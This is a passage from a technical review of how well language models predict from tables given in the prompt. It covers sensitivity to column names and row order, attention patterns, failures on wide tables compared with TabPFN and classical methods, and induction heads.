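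The length of the prompt may be partly responsible. The numbers had about 15 digits after the decimal point, so at three digits per token each takes about seven tokens, and the numbers in 500 rows take nearly 40,000. Vacareanu and colleagues rounded to two decimals, and GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 rows in their tests. Ten columns may also be too many for this model. The Qwen-3 models that came close to Gaussian process regression in the tests by Akata and colleagues were given at most four. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a small model simply lacking the ability.

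### Five changes to the prompt

Liu and colleagues then repeated the predictions with one change at a time:

- **Names:** "X0", "X1" and so on became "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
- **Column order:** they shuffled the columns in the same way in every row.
- **Digits:** they rounded the numbers from 15 decimals to 10.
- **Format:** they replaced sentences with JSON, a format that programmers use for pairs of names and values.
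- **Row order:** they reversed the solved rows. For fine-tuning, they changed the random seed, which alters the order of training.

They defined sensitivity as the relative change in the mean absolute error (MAE):

sensitivity = |MAE before − MAE after| / MAE before

For normal inputs, the sensitivity of GPT-4o-mini in percent was:

| Change | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
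| Names | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| Column order | 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Digits | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Format | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Row order | 34.0 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

On exponential inputs, renaming the columns changed the error by 82 percent with 10 rows, 40 percent with 20 and 6 percent with 500. The formula gives the size of a change but not its direction. With 10 rows the error probably rose, because an 82 percent fall from 0.87 would leave an implausibly low error of 0.16. An 82 percent rise would bring it to 1.59, the same error as always predicting the mean. So the new names apparently removed all the benefit of the 10 rows, even though they contain no information.

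Reversing the rows raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48 with 10 rows, and from 0.77 to 1.02 with 20. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the examples were in no particular order, the errors for reversed rows fell to 1.26 and 0.89, but much of the effect remained. With 500 rows, reversal changed the error by only 2 percent without the added sentence and by 6 percent with it.

They found no clear pattern in the sensitivities, except that the effect of row order shrinks as rows are added, for both kinds of input. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports the same trend for classification tasks, but not for prompts whose examples include written-out reasoning.

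### How much of this is noise?

Commercial language models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, even when configured not to. Liu and colleagues therefore ran every original prompt twice. For each test row, they compared how much the answer differed between the two runs with how much it differed when they changed the prompt. Changing the prompt had a significantly larger effect than rerunning it in all but two settings, both of which involved fine-tuning.

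This comparison also shows that low sensitivity doesn't mean a model's predictions are stable, because sensitivity measures only the change in average error. Suppose a model's errors on two test rows are 0.2 and 1.0, and reordering the columns turns them into 1.0 and 0.2. Both predictions have changed a lot, but the average error is the same, so the sensitivity is zero. With 20 rows of normal inputs, shuffling the columns changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by only 0.1 percent, yet individual predictions moved significantly more than they did between identical runs.

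Random forests also involve chance. Their sensitivity was at most 0.15 percent, about the same as the effect of choosing a new random seed. But the forests had 4,000 training rows, and any method with a random component is less stable with ten rows. Linear regression is a fairer comparison because row and column order don't affect its predictions, regardless of the number of rows.

Researchers also disagree about how much sensitivity is acceptable. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured how much a language model's loss varied across random orders of the same examples, in text classification and linear regression. The standard deviation was about 11 percent of the average loss, which the paper calls relatively minor. Several of the changes that Liu and colleagues find alarming are smaller than that. An 11 percent variation matters to someone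 whose loan depends on a single prediction, though it may not matter to someone comparing average scores.

### Llama and its attention to the first and last rows

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for 10 and 20 rows of exponential inputs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its errors of 0.79 and 0.68 were lower than GPT-4o-mini's, and it was far less sensitive to most of the changes. Renaming the columns changed its error by 3 percent with 10 rows and 1 percent with 20. Changing the row or column order had the largest effects, just under 10 percent. The 82 percent figure is therefore not typical of language models. Llama's prompt also presented the solved rows as earlier turns of a conversation, whereas GPT-4o-mini's presented them as one list.

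Since Llama's weights are public, the researchers could also examine its attention. For each solved row k, they added up the attention that the tokens of the predicted number gave to the tokens of that row:

RowAttn(k) = (1/|O|) Σ Attn(o, p)

The sum runs over all output tokens o and all tokens p in row k, and |O| is the number of output tokens. Attn(o, p) is the attention from o to p, averaged over the model's 32 attention heads.

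The first and last rows received more attention than the middle rows. Within each row, the names and values of the first and last columns also received more attention. The pattern persisted when the researchers used a different set of 20 rows and when they shuffled the columns, so it depends on position more than content. If the model gives extra weight to whichever rows are at the ends, that would explain why reversing the rows matters.

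Unequal attention is a problem here because it depends on the rows' position, not because it is unequal. Least squares also gives rows unequal influence, depending on their inputs and the query. Attention scores are only indirect evidence of influence, because a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little to the output. Liu and colleagues note that the first tokens of a text often receive a lot of attention even if they carry no meaning. A stronger test would even out the attention inside the model and check whether the predictions became more stable.

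### Transformers built for tables

TabPFN's developers tried to make it ignore the order of rows and columns, but Liu and colleagues found that it does so only approximately. They tested it on 100 random datasets with exponential inputs:

| | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to column order | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
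| Sensitivity to digits | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity to row order | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

They argue that even these small effects are unacceptable, and compare them to a calculator whose sums depend on the order of the numbers. That standard is too strict for a statistical estimate. With ten rows, TabPFN's error varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.28, about ten times the effect of column order. With 500 rows, its error fell to a tenth of what it was, so a 1 percent change does not show that TabPFN fails to fit functions.

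Column order can affect accuracy on real tables enough to matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shuffled the columns of several dozen datasets and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy over 15 trials. The median gap was 2.7 percentage points for TabPFN and 1.5 for TabICL v2, and the largest gaps were 8 and 5.3 points, respectively.

In the table, GPT-4o-mini and Llama did about as well as TabPFN with 10 or 20 rows. With 500 rows, TabPFN's error was 0.10 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.78. The language model's main weakness on this task was that it failed to use more data.

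### Models from 2026

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B are small, old models. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, ran similar tests on newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off. They used ten real datasets with 3,481 test rows, and the model had to choose a class for each row. Their measure is stricter than a change in average error, because they counted how many individual decisions changed:

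| Change | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same request sent again) | 13.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Columns shuffled | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Columns reversed | 23.1% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| Sentences instead of a list of values | 17.5% | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| JSON instead of a list of values | 17.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

GPT-6 Luna ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random, so its decisions often changed even when the request was identical. For the other two models, nearly all the changed decisions must be due to the new layout. Across six different rewrites, about a third of their decisions changed at least once.

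Overall performance changed much less. Zhang and colleagues measured it with macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. GPT-6 Luna scored 62.5 out of 100 on the original prompts and between 60.3 and 66.5 on the rewritten ones. The decisions that changed were mostly borderline cases, which the models got right about as often as wrong. In such cases, a shift in probability from 51 to 49 percent is enough to reverse the decision.

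These prompts contained no solved rows, so the test mainly measures how consistently the models apply background knowledge. In another test, with 16 solved rows, the researchers mixed the classes together instead of grouping them, or wrote the rows as text instead of lists of values. This changed 7 to 8 percent of Qwen's decisions, 15 percent of Llama's and 14 percent of GPT-6 Luna's, but Luna's decisions changed about as often when the same request was repeated. No model's score changed by more than 3 points.

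So newer and larger models still lack invariance, but this affects their average performance only modestly. GPT-4's accuracy on new tables also barely changed when Bordt and colleagues altered the digits, and Garnelo and Czarnecki found that rounding and format had little effect on Claude. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on reading and manipulating tables, reports that reasoning models such as GPT-5 are becoming less sensitive to format. Shuffling the rows still lowered scores on that benchmark, and shuffling the columns lowered them more.

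Zhang and colleagues did not rename any columns, so we can't tell from their results whether renaming, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, still affects current models. Newer models can benefit from more rows, though. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 62.5 with no solved rows to 69.3 with as many as fit in the prompt (30 to 681, depending on the dataset), and Qwen's rose from 52.2 to 67.1. A recent version of TabPFN improved more. With four rows it scored 51.5, well below GPT-6 Luna's 64.9, but with as many as fit it scored 77.8, well above GPT-6 Luna.

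### Averaging over layouts

A user can reduce the dependence on row order by asking for the same prediction with the rows in several random orders and averaging the answers. If the errors due to order are independent, averaging ten answers cuts their typical size to about a third (1/√10). An average over every possible order would not depend on row order at all. Errors that are the same in every order would remain.

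Zhang and colleagues similarly combined each model's answers to every row written in five formats, which raised the scores of six of their seven models by 2.0 to 6.4 points. But most of the gain came from avoiding the original list of values, the weakest format for those six models. The best single format did about as well or better. Averaging over row orders could help more if a model mainly uses the rows at the ends, because each new order would put different rows there.

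Liu and colleagues accept that averaging predictions over several prompts may give accurate results, but they don't think it addresses the underlying problem, which is that the model can't distinguish what is relevant to the task. The averaged predictions are a legitimate fitted function for someone who only wants to use them, but for someone studying the model, they are the product of a procedure that a person designed to remove a known defect.

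### Queries outside the range of the examples

Reordering a table does not change its data. Testing whether the fitted rule still works for inputs unlike the examples is more demanding. When a table has many columns and few rows, almost every query is unlike the examples.

In a single column, a new value falls between the smallest and largest of n earlier ones with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With ten independent columns and ten example rows, a new row falls within the examples' range in every column with probability (9/11)¹⁰, or about 13 percent. So about 87 percent of the test rows in the ten-row experiment by Liu and colleagues would be outside that range in at least one column. With 500 example rows, only about 4 percent would be.

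Even a correctly fitted function becomes less accurate outside this range. For a straight line fitted to n points, the variance of the error in the line at input x is

σ² [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise and x̄ is the average input. With 50 points, noise of 0.1 and inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.014 at the centre and 0.14 ten units away. Some loss of accuracy is therefore normal. It counts against a model only if it is much larger than that of a method which fits the right kind of function.

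The examples may not make clear which kind of function produced them, so *Elicitation Matters* (2026) names it in the prompt. The model receives two points, is told whether they come from a straight line or a bell curve, and has to predict outputs for inputs far outside the range from −5 to 5. The correct predictions keep growing or falling for the line and approach zero for the bell curve. Without the name, the two points could come from either, and a wrong prediction would only show that the model had a different prior.

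### De Wynter's nine tasks

The largest study of shifted inputs, by de Wynter, uses strings of symbols instead of tables. It tests in-context learning against the definition of learning from the first section, which requires a learner to stay accurate when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter treats a frozen model together with its prompt as the learner. The input is the instructions, the examples and the query, and the output is the most probable label.

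De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Eight tasks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string contains the pattern "abcabb", and one requires a number. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples. Five percent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95 percent.

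The table covers the five tasks with a conventional baseline, which is the best of a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The average is for the prompt type and number of examples that worked best across the models.

| Task | Language models, average | Best language model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern in a string | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |
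| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Check operations on a stack | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61% | 77% | 72% |

The conventional methods beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but beat the best one on only one task. Neither comparison is quite fair. The conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100. But many of the best prompts also described the task in words, which a conventional method can't use.

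One variation removes this advantage by replacing the instructions with random words. With enough examples, average accuracy still reached 92 percent on the pattern task and 80 percent on counting zeros, almost the same as with real instructions. The models must therefore have worked out these two tasks largely from the examples, unless they recognised the tasks from training. On the reversal task, accuracy was 51 percent, no better than guessing.

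More examples generally helped, and shuffling them made little difference to average accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, who saw the largest effects of order with 10 or 20 rows. Also, small shifts in predictions can change a numerical error without changing accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

### What happened when the inputs changed

De Wynter generated the strings with random processes and changed the processes' probabilities to create five test sets, one like the examples and four increasingly different from them. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, most steeply for prompts that told the model to write out its reasoning (average slope −1.4) and least steeply for prompts that contained only examples (−0.4). If these slopes are in percentage points per step between test sets, accuracy fell by a total of about 6 points for the reasoning prompts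 and 2 points for the examples-only prompts.

These changes are small for a result that de Wynter describes as brittleness, but the averages may hide larger effects. With only examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy averaged between 28 and 50 percent over all tasks and numbers of examples, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Accuracy that low can't fall much further. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was higher and also fell more, with a slope of −2.7, or about 11 points in total.

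The conventional methods also did worse on the shifted inputs in every task except counting zeros. Any learner can fail when the test inputs are sufficiently unlike the examples, so these failures aren't specific to language models. The large differences between related tasks are more informative. Computer scientists usually classify finding a pattern and checking a path through a maze as needing the same simple kind of machine, but the models' best average accuracy was 94 percent on the first task and 63 percent on the second.

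*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the more pessimistic reading. It tested language models on simple, randomly sampled artificial languages that the models can't have seen in training. They predicted the next symbol less accurately than n-gram models, which only count how often each symbol follows the few before it.

### From strings to tables

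These results apply only partly to tables. In most of de Wynter's tasks, the shifted inputs were also longer. For example, the average string in the pattern task grew from 40 to 179 characters. Every row of a table has the same columns, so a shift changes the values but not the length of the row.

Similar examples are also usually more useful in tables. Two houses of nearly the same size usually have similar prices, but similar strings are almost no help in predicting whether a string has an even number of zeros. A model could therefore fail on strings and still interpolate well between the rows of a table.

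That advantage disappears far from the examples, where a model needs the right global rule. The best evidence with numeric inputs still comes from the small transformers of Garg and colleagues, which predicted well when the query came from a different region but failed when the inputs were three times as large. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but expects them to do better on these tasks while remaining sensitive to shifted inputs. A reasoning model could write down an equation and apply it to a number of any size, so its success would depend more on choosing the right equation than on how close the examples are.

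## How the number of columns changes the result

The more columns a table has, the more ways a query can differ from the examples, so most methods need more rows for wider tables. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with random tables that neither model could have seen. They filled each row with normally distributed numbers and gave each column a random weight. A row's label was 1 if the weighted sum of its values was at least zero, and 0 otherwise.

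With two columns and 20 solved rows, both models did about as well as logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour rule. With more columns, the language models' accuracy fell faster than that of the conventional methods. With eight columns, GPT-3.5 hardly improved as the number of rows rose to 200. GPT-4 improved steadily, and at 200 rows it roughly matched the nearest-neighbour rule but still trailed logistic regression.

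Geometry explains why copying the nearest row works badly on wide tables of this kind. If we draw two rows as arrows from the origin, with an angle θ between them, random coefficients give them the same label with probability

1 − θ/180°

Two rows share a label 90 percent of the time when the angle between them is 18°, but only half the time when it is 90°. With two columns, one random row in six is within 30° of the query, compared with fewer than one in 250,000 with 16 columns. With 16 columns, predicting the query's label from the nearest of 20 rows is therefore right only about two times in three. Logistic regression does better with enough rows, because it uses all of them to estimate the coefficients.

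Wei and colleagues found in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that the largest Codex model was right 69 percent of the time when a linear rule set the labels and the prompt had 32 examples with 16 columns. By the same calculation, copying the label of the nearest row should do about as well.

### Five possible reasons for failure

Garnelo and Czarnecki investigated why language models perform worse than decades-old methods on ordinary tables. Garnelo works at Fundamental, which builds tabular foundation models and so has a stake in the answer. The two describe the company's approach in *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*.

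They gave Claude Opus 4.6 all the solved rows and all the test rows in one message, with no tools. From 19 tables, they dropped four that Claude seemed to remember and four on which no conventional method beat guessing. This left nine real tables with 4 to 60 columns and two synthetic ones with 32. One of the tables dropped because no method beat guessing contains tic-tac-toe positions, which standard methods usually learn very well, so something may have gone wrong when they prepared it.

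They measured performance with a normalised score:

(accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best conventional accuracy − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. That rule scores 0, and the best conventional method on the original table scores 1. Claude averaged 0.42. The researchers then tested five explanations for this low score by changing one thing at a time:

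| Possible reason | Change | Effect on Claude's score |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Small rise |
| The text format hides the columns | Add the correct labels as an extra column | Near-perfect at most widths |
| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | None |
| The prompt asks for too many predictions | Split the test rows into two or four batches | None (0.42, 0.41 and 0.41) |
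| The table has too many columns | Vary the number of columns by random projection | Fell as columns increased |

Garnelo and Czarnecki separated the classes by shifting every row of one class along the line between the two class averages. After the last shift, there was a clear gap between the classes, and all the conventional methods succeeded. Claude still got only about 40 percent of the way from majority guessing to full accuracy. It evidently wasn't copying the nearest row on these tables, because doing so would have given the right answers.

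The test with an extra column of labels shows that Claude can find and copy one column among as many as 60. This rules out the possibility that Claude can't read a column in comma-separated text. But the test doesn't compare different text formats, and copying an answer is much easier than weighing thirty weak clues.

Rounding more directly tests an explanation from *TabGemma* (2025), which names the way language models split decimals into tokens as one of two main obstacles to predicting from tables, along with limited room for examples. Claude did no better with one decimal place than with eight. The prompts in this test were also much shorter, averaging about 17,600 tokens versus about 33,000 in the tests of separation and copying, so long prompts are probably not the main problem either.

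The smallest batches in the test of batch size contained between about 8 and 35 rows, so the test did not cover single-prediction prompts, which most other studies use. At the listed price of $5 per million tokens, predicting each of the 3,595 rows once in its own prompt would have cost roughly $500, about half the whole study's cost for input tokens.

### The same information in more columns

Tables with more columns usually differ in other ways too, so comparing a narrow table with a wide one can't isolate the effect of width. Random projection avoids this problem by replacing the columns of one table with random mixtures of them. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the original ones:

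z = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_D x_D

Here D is the original number of columns, and each new column has its own random weights r. Experimenters can make any number of these mixtures, and a 1984 theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss shows that enough of them nearly preserve the distances between rows, apart from a common change of scale. With suitable weights, the typical error in a squared distance is √(2/d) times its value, where d is the number of new columns. This is 100 percent for two columns and 25 percent for 32.

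A narrow projection therefore loses a lot of information and a wide one loses little, so a good method should improve as the projection gets wider. The eight conventional methods improved or stayed level, and only Claude got worse. From about 16 columns on, it did no better on most tables than always choosing the most common class.

Garnelo and Czarnecki then did the reverse, expanding simple two-column tasks to between 4 and 64 columns. For example, four new columns could be 0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂, 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ and −0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂. The row (1, 2) would then become (0.2, 1.3, 1.4, −1.5). Any two of the new columns determine the original row, so a model could ignore the others and solve a slightly skewed version of the two-column task.

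Even so, Claude's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of columns grew, while the conventional methods again stayed level or improved. This is the study's best evidence that extra columns can make a language model less accurate even when the underlying relation is no more complicated.

A decline would be less informative if the tables were actually more complicated. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, generated tables whose rows varied in an estimated 5 to 32 independent directions. They gave GPT-4o-mini no solved rows and scored how well it ranked the test rows, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell from 0.61 on the simplest tables to 0.53 on the most complex. TabPFN-3 Plus, which received 16 solved rows, also did worse on the more complex tables, so this decline isn't specific to language models.

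In the projection experiment, the effect of the number of columns varies a lot between tables. The correlation between Claude's score and the number of columns was −0.21, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. A straight line also fits the decline poorly, because the score reaches zero by about 16 columns and has little room to fall after that. The average slope of −0.009 per column is therefore a poor guide to how Claude's score will change on a particular table.

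### What Claude resembles with two columns

With two columns, researchers can map a model's predictions and compare them with those of known methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki used 20 tasks with patterns such as blobs, rings, spirals and checkerboards. For each task, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and asked for the class at 400 points on a grid. They repeated this with the grid points in ten different orders and took a majority vote at each point.

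Among 252 versions of conventional classifiers, the closest match to Claude's maps was a Gaussian process in which only fairly close points influence each other. It agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of grid points, compared with 91.0 percent for the 1-NN rule. Most disagreements with the Gaussian process were near the borders between classes. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, also most resembled methods based on distance.

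Some of this agreement arises because both methods get the right answers. If two methods each classify 95 percent of a two-class grid correctly, they must agree on at least 90 percent of it, however differently they work. The comparison is most informative where methods normally disagree. For example, a single straight boundary can't reproduce a checkerboard, so a close match on such tasks is evidence against a purely linear rule.

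Claude's agreement with the Gaussian process and its agreement with 1-NN differ by only 0.6 percentage points, or about 48 of the 8,000 grid points, which is too little to say which of them Claude resembles more. Agreement also can't show how the network arrives at its predictions, because other calculations could produce nearly the same map. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) proves that a transformer with one attention layer can learn the nearest-neighbour rule, so a mechanism of this kind is possible.

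Maps of older models look much less orderly. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) asked models for the class at each of 2,500 grid points, using a separate prompt for each point. Even with 128 examples and classes that a straight line could separate, all the models they tested, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions. Small changes in a point's position could change its predicted class.

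More examples raised accuracy but didn't remove the fragments. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B grew about as fast as that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier with smooth boundaries. Zhao and colleagues also found that reordering the examples or renaming the classes moved the boundaries. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples didn't make its map smoother, but fine-tuning a Llama model on 1,000 other classification tasks did if the training changed its attention layers or the layer that converts tokens into vectors.

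The nearest-neighbour rule also produces jagged boundaries, but each separate region contains at least one example. Any isolated region without an example must come from another rule or from noise.

Claude's maps may be tidier partly because of the majority vote, which Zhao and colleagues didn't use. A model might follow a fixed rule in 70 percent of its answers and give the opposite class in the rest. If the errors are independent, a vote over ten answers would match the rule about 90 percent of the time.

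### What added noise can and cannot show

On the 11 main tables, the closest of the 252 conventional classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8 percent of predictions. The 30 closest all had agreement rates between 64.0 and 64.8 percent, and they included methods as different as shallow random forests and very smooth Gaussian processes.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude uses an ordinary method but guesses more often as tables get wider. They replaced some of each classifier's predictions with the most common class, let the probability of replacement depend on the number of columns, and tuned it to maximise agreement with Claude. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, and they concluded that no standard method with added noise behaves like Claude.

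The test can't support that conclusion. For tables of a given width, let A be the classifier's agreement with Claude, M the agreement between Claude and the most common class, and z the probability of replacement. The expected agreement is then

(1 − z)A + zM

This is a weighted average of A and M, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. For instance, if A is 64 percent and M is 60 percent, any replacement lowers the agreement. The small improvement shows that Claude didn't often choose the most common class where the classifier disagreed with it, though Claude may have guessed in other ways.

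If Claude applied a standard method to 30 percent of the rows in a two-class table and guessed at random on the rest, it would agree with that method on 65 percent of the rows, because half of its guesses would match by chance. Adding random errors to the method's predictions wouldn't improve the match, since those errors would mostly fall on different rows from Claude's. The measured agreement is therefore compatible with a standard method plus a lot of random guessing.

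Repeating the same prompts would be a better test. If Claude gave its own most common answer only 65 percent of the time, no fixed rule could match it more often than that. This check is especially important because Claude ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random. The study took the most common of ten answers for the two-column tasks but used single answers for the main tables, so the drop in agreement from 91.6 to 64.8 percent partly reflects a difference in method.

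### Rules that fail to match the data

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to explain its predictions on the 20 two-column tasks. This time it received 160 labelled points and had to classify 40 new ones, describe its rule in words and write the rule as a short formula. The researchers drew the boundary that each formula implied and judged by eye whether it fitted the true pattern:

| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
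|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The rule Claude stated failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In ten of those, its predictions were also wrong, so they may have followed the stated rule. In the other four, its predictions were good, which is clearer evidence that an explanation can differ from the calculation behind the answers, as Claude 3 Opus's explanations did in the regression tests by Vacareanu and colleagues.

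The required format alone could produce such a mismatch. If a model compares each query with nearby examples, its rule depends on the positions of all 160 points. No short formula describes that rule, so the model would have to report a simpler one that it doesn't use.

The ten tasks with bad predictions are puzzling, because they had only two columns and Claude had far more examples than in the mapping test. Having to state a rule may have made its predictions worse, and there was no majority vote to correct random errors.

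The tests also differed in where the labels were. The mapping test put each label next to its point. The explanation test and the main tables put the points in one file and the labels in another, so Claude had to match the two files line by line. Adding columns makes each row longer, which could make the matching harder, while conventional methods receive the rows already paired with their labels.

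### Why other studies found no collapse

Two studies seem to contradict the finding that extra columns are so harmful. Akata and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in error between functions with one input and functions with four. Ma and colleagues found that language models did about as well as TabPFN and other strong methods on real tables with up to 30 named columns.

| Study and model | Columns | Output | Predictions per prompt | Result |
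|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, GPT-4 | 2 or more | Class | 1 | Fell behind as columns increased |
| Akata and colleagues, Qwen-3 | 1 to 4 | Number | 1 | No noticeable effect |
| Ma and colleagues, five models | 4 to 30 | Number | 1 | Level with the best methods at 100 rows |
| Garnelo and Czarnecki, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 to 60 | Class | About 8 to 138 | Down to guessing by about 16 columns |

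The results with up to four inputs conflict least with the others. Even if Garnelo and Czarnecki's average slope is accurate, it implies a loss of only about 0.03 between one column and four. A difference of that size is even harder to detect in Akata and colleagues' experiment because the noise level is uncertain.

The results on real tables are a more serious challenge. With 100 rows and correct names, the median R² of the five language models was higher than that of the three best conventional methods on 10 of the 20 tables. One of the five was Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model that did badly in the projection test, so a general weakness of Claude models with numbers can't explain the difference.

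However, Ma and colleagues don't break their results down by the number of columns, and they describe their tables as relatively low-dimensional. Their median result could be good even if the results on the few widest tables were poor. The experiments also differ in at least five ways that could affect the results.

Missing column names probably explain little of the failure Garnelo and Czarnecki reported. They labelled the columns only with numbers, but their prompts contained at least 120 solved rows. Names added only 0.04 to the median R² at 100 rows, and Claude Opus 4.5 came close to TabPFN without them.

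A numerical output carries more information than a class label. Without noise, 32 exact outputs are enough to determine a linear function of 32 columns, while a wide range of linear functions would fit 32 yes-or-no labels. Scoring also differs, since a nearly correct number gets most of the credit and a wrong class gets none.

This could make wide classification tables harder for language models, but conventional methods had the same labels and their performance didn't collapse. Regression isn't always easier. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a linear function of ten columns, its error on normally distributed inputs was no lower with 500 rows than with 10.

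A model that predicts a whole batch of rows at once must keep track of which prediction belongs to which row. Garnelo and Czarnecki saw no benefit from smaller batches, but they didn't test single rows. Bordt and colleagues asked for one prediction at a time, and GPT-4 still fell behind as they added columns. In the two-column mapping test, Claude handled 100 points per prompt without obvious trouble. Batch size may make the problem worse, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

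Nobody has tested whether putting the labels in a separate file affects the scores. The separate file can't explain the results of Bordt and colleagues, who put each label directly after its row, but it could explain why Claude's scores fell as low as guessing. Moving each label next to its row would be an easy way to test this.

In many real tables, a few columns carry most of the information about the output, often through a simple relationship, such as price rising with size. A model can predict fairly well by finding those columns. Random projection mixes the columns, which spreads that information over every new column and leaves none informative by itself.

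Differences in scale between columns make the mixture harder to use. In the Australian credit table, one column has values up to about 100,000, while several contain only zeros and ones. Garnelo and Czarnecki didn't rescale the columns, so the large one dominates nearly every mixture. Recovering the small ones requires subtracting large, nearly equal numbers. A linear method can do this exactly, but a language model has to do it from digits.

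Mixing is the most convincing of these explanations, because it fits results from several other experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 did well with 60 columns when one of them contained the answer. Claude 3 Opus was among the best methods on linear functions when only one input mattered, but did worse than random forest when three out of ten did. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, every column mattered, and the language models did badly. The number of columns a model has to combine seems to matter more than the number in the table.

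A direct test would compare each original table with a projection onto the same number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran both conditions but don't report this comparison. Claude's average of 0.42 on the original tables is well above its scores on wide projections, but four of the original tables have fewer than ten columns and could account for most of that average. Mixing also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude failed on the expanded two-column tasks, where it could have ignored all but two of the columns.

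### Tests on newer models

Garnelo and Czarnecki used only Claude Opus 4.6 for the tests with more than two columns. The closest evidence from newer models is Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. Their prompts gave the columns' real names and asked for one prediction at a time, which removes two of the possible handicaps. With about 64 or more solved rows, TabPFN-3.5 and conventional methods trained on the same rows still did at least as well as the language models.

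Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of columns, so their results don't show whether newer models still get worse as tables get wider. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Prior Labs acknowledges that benchmarks for properly comparing language models with tabular foundation models barely exist. The company makes TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, so it would benefit from showing that language models do badly.

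## What has been found inside language models

Accuracy alone can't show how a model makes its predictions, and the rules that models generate to explain their predictions often don't match them. If a model's weights are public, researchers can study the calculation itself. So far they have mostly studied words, arbitrary labels and simple sums, and have done very little work on tables.

Most studies focus on attention heads. Each attention layer contains many parallel heads, each with its own weights for selecting earlier tokens and passing on information from them. To test what a head contributes, researchers replace its output with an average (ablation) or with its output from a run on a different prompt (patching), and check whether the answer changes. This gives stronger evidence than a probe, which can show only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses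 it.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models on tasks that involve reading tables. Attention covered the whole table in the early layers and narrowed to the relevant cells in the middle layers, and the late layers amplified their contribution. This describes how a model finds a value that is already in the table, but an output predicted from examples usually isn't in any cell. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied ablation and patching to a tabular foundation model, but TabPFN takes in numbers directly and has never processed text.

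### Copying what came before

The best-known mechanism for using a prompt is the induction head. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together:

1. At each token, the first head copies in information about the token just before it. The representation of B now records that A came before it.
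2. When A appears again, the second head searches for tokens that have A recorded as their predecessor, and finds B.
3. The second head copies B to the current position, which raises the probability that the model outputs B next.

Exact copying can't predict the output for a new number. Suppose a prompt lists the pairs "7 15" and "9 19", which follow the rule 2x + 1. If the next input is 7, an induction head can copy the 15 that followed the earlier 7. If the next input is 8, the prompt contains neither an earlier 8 to match nor the correct output, 17.

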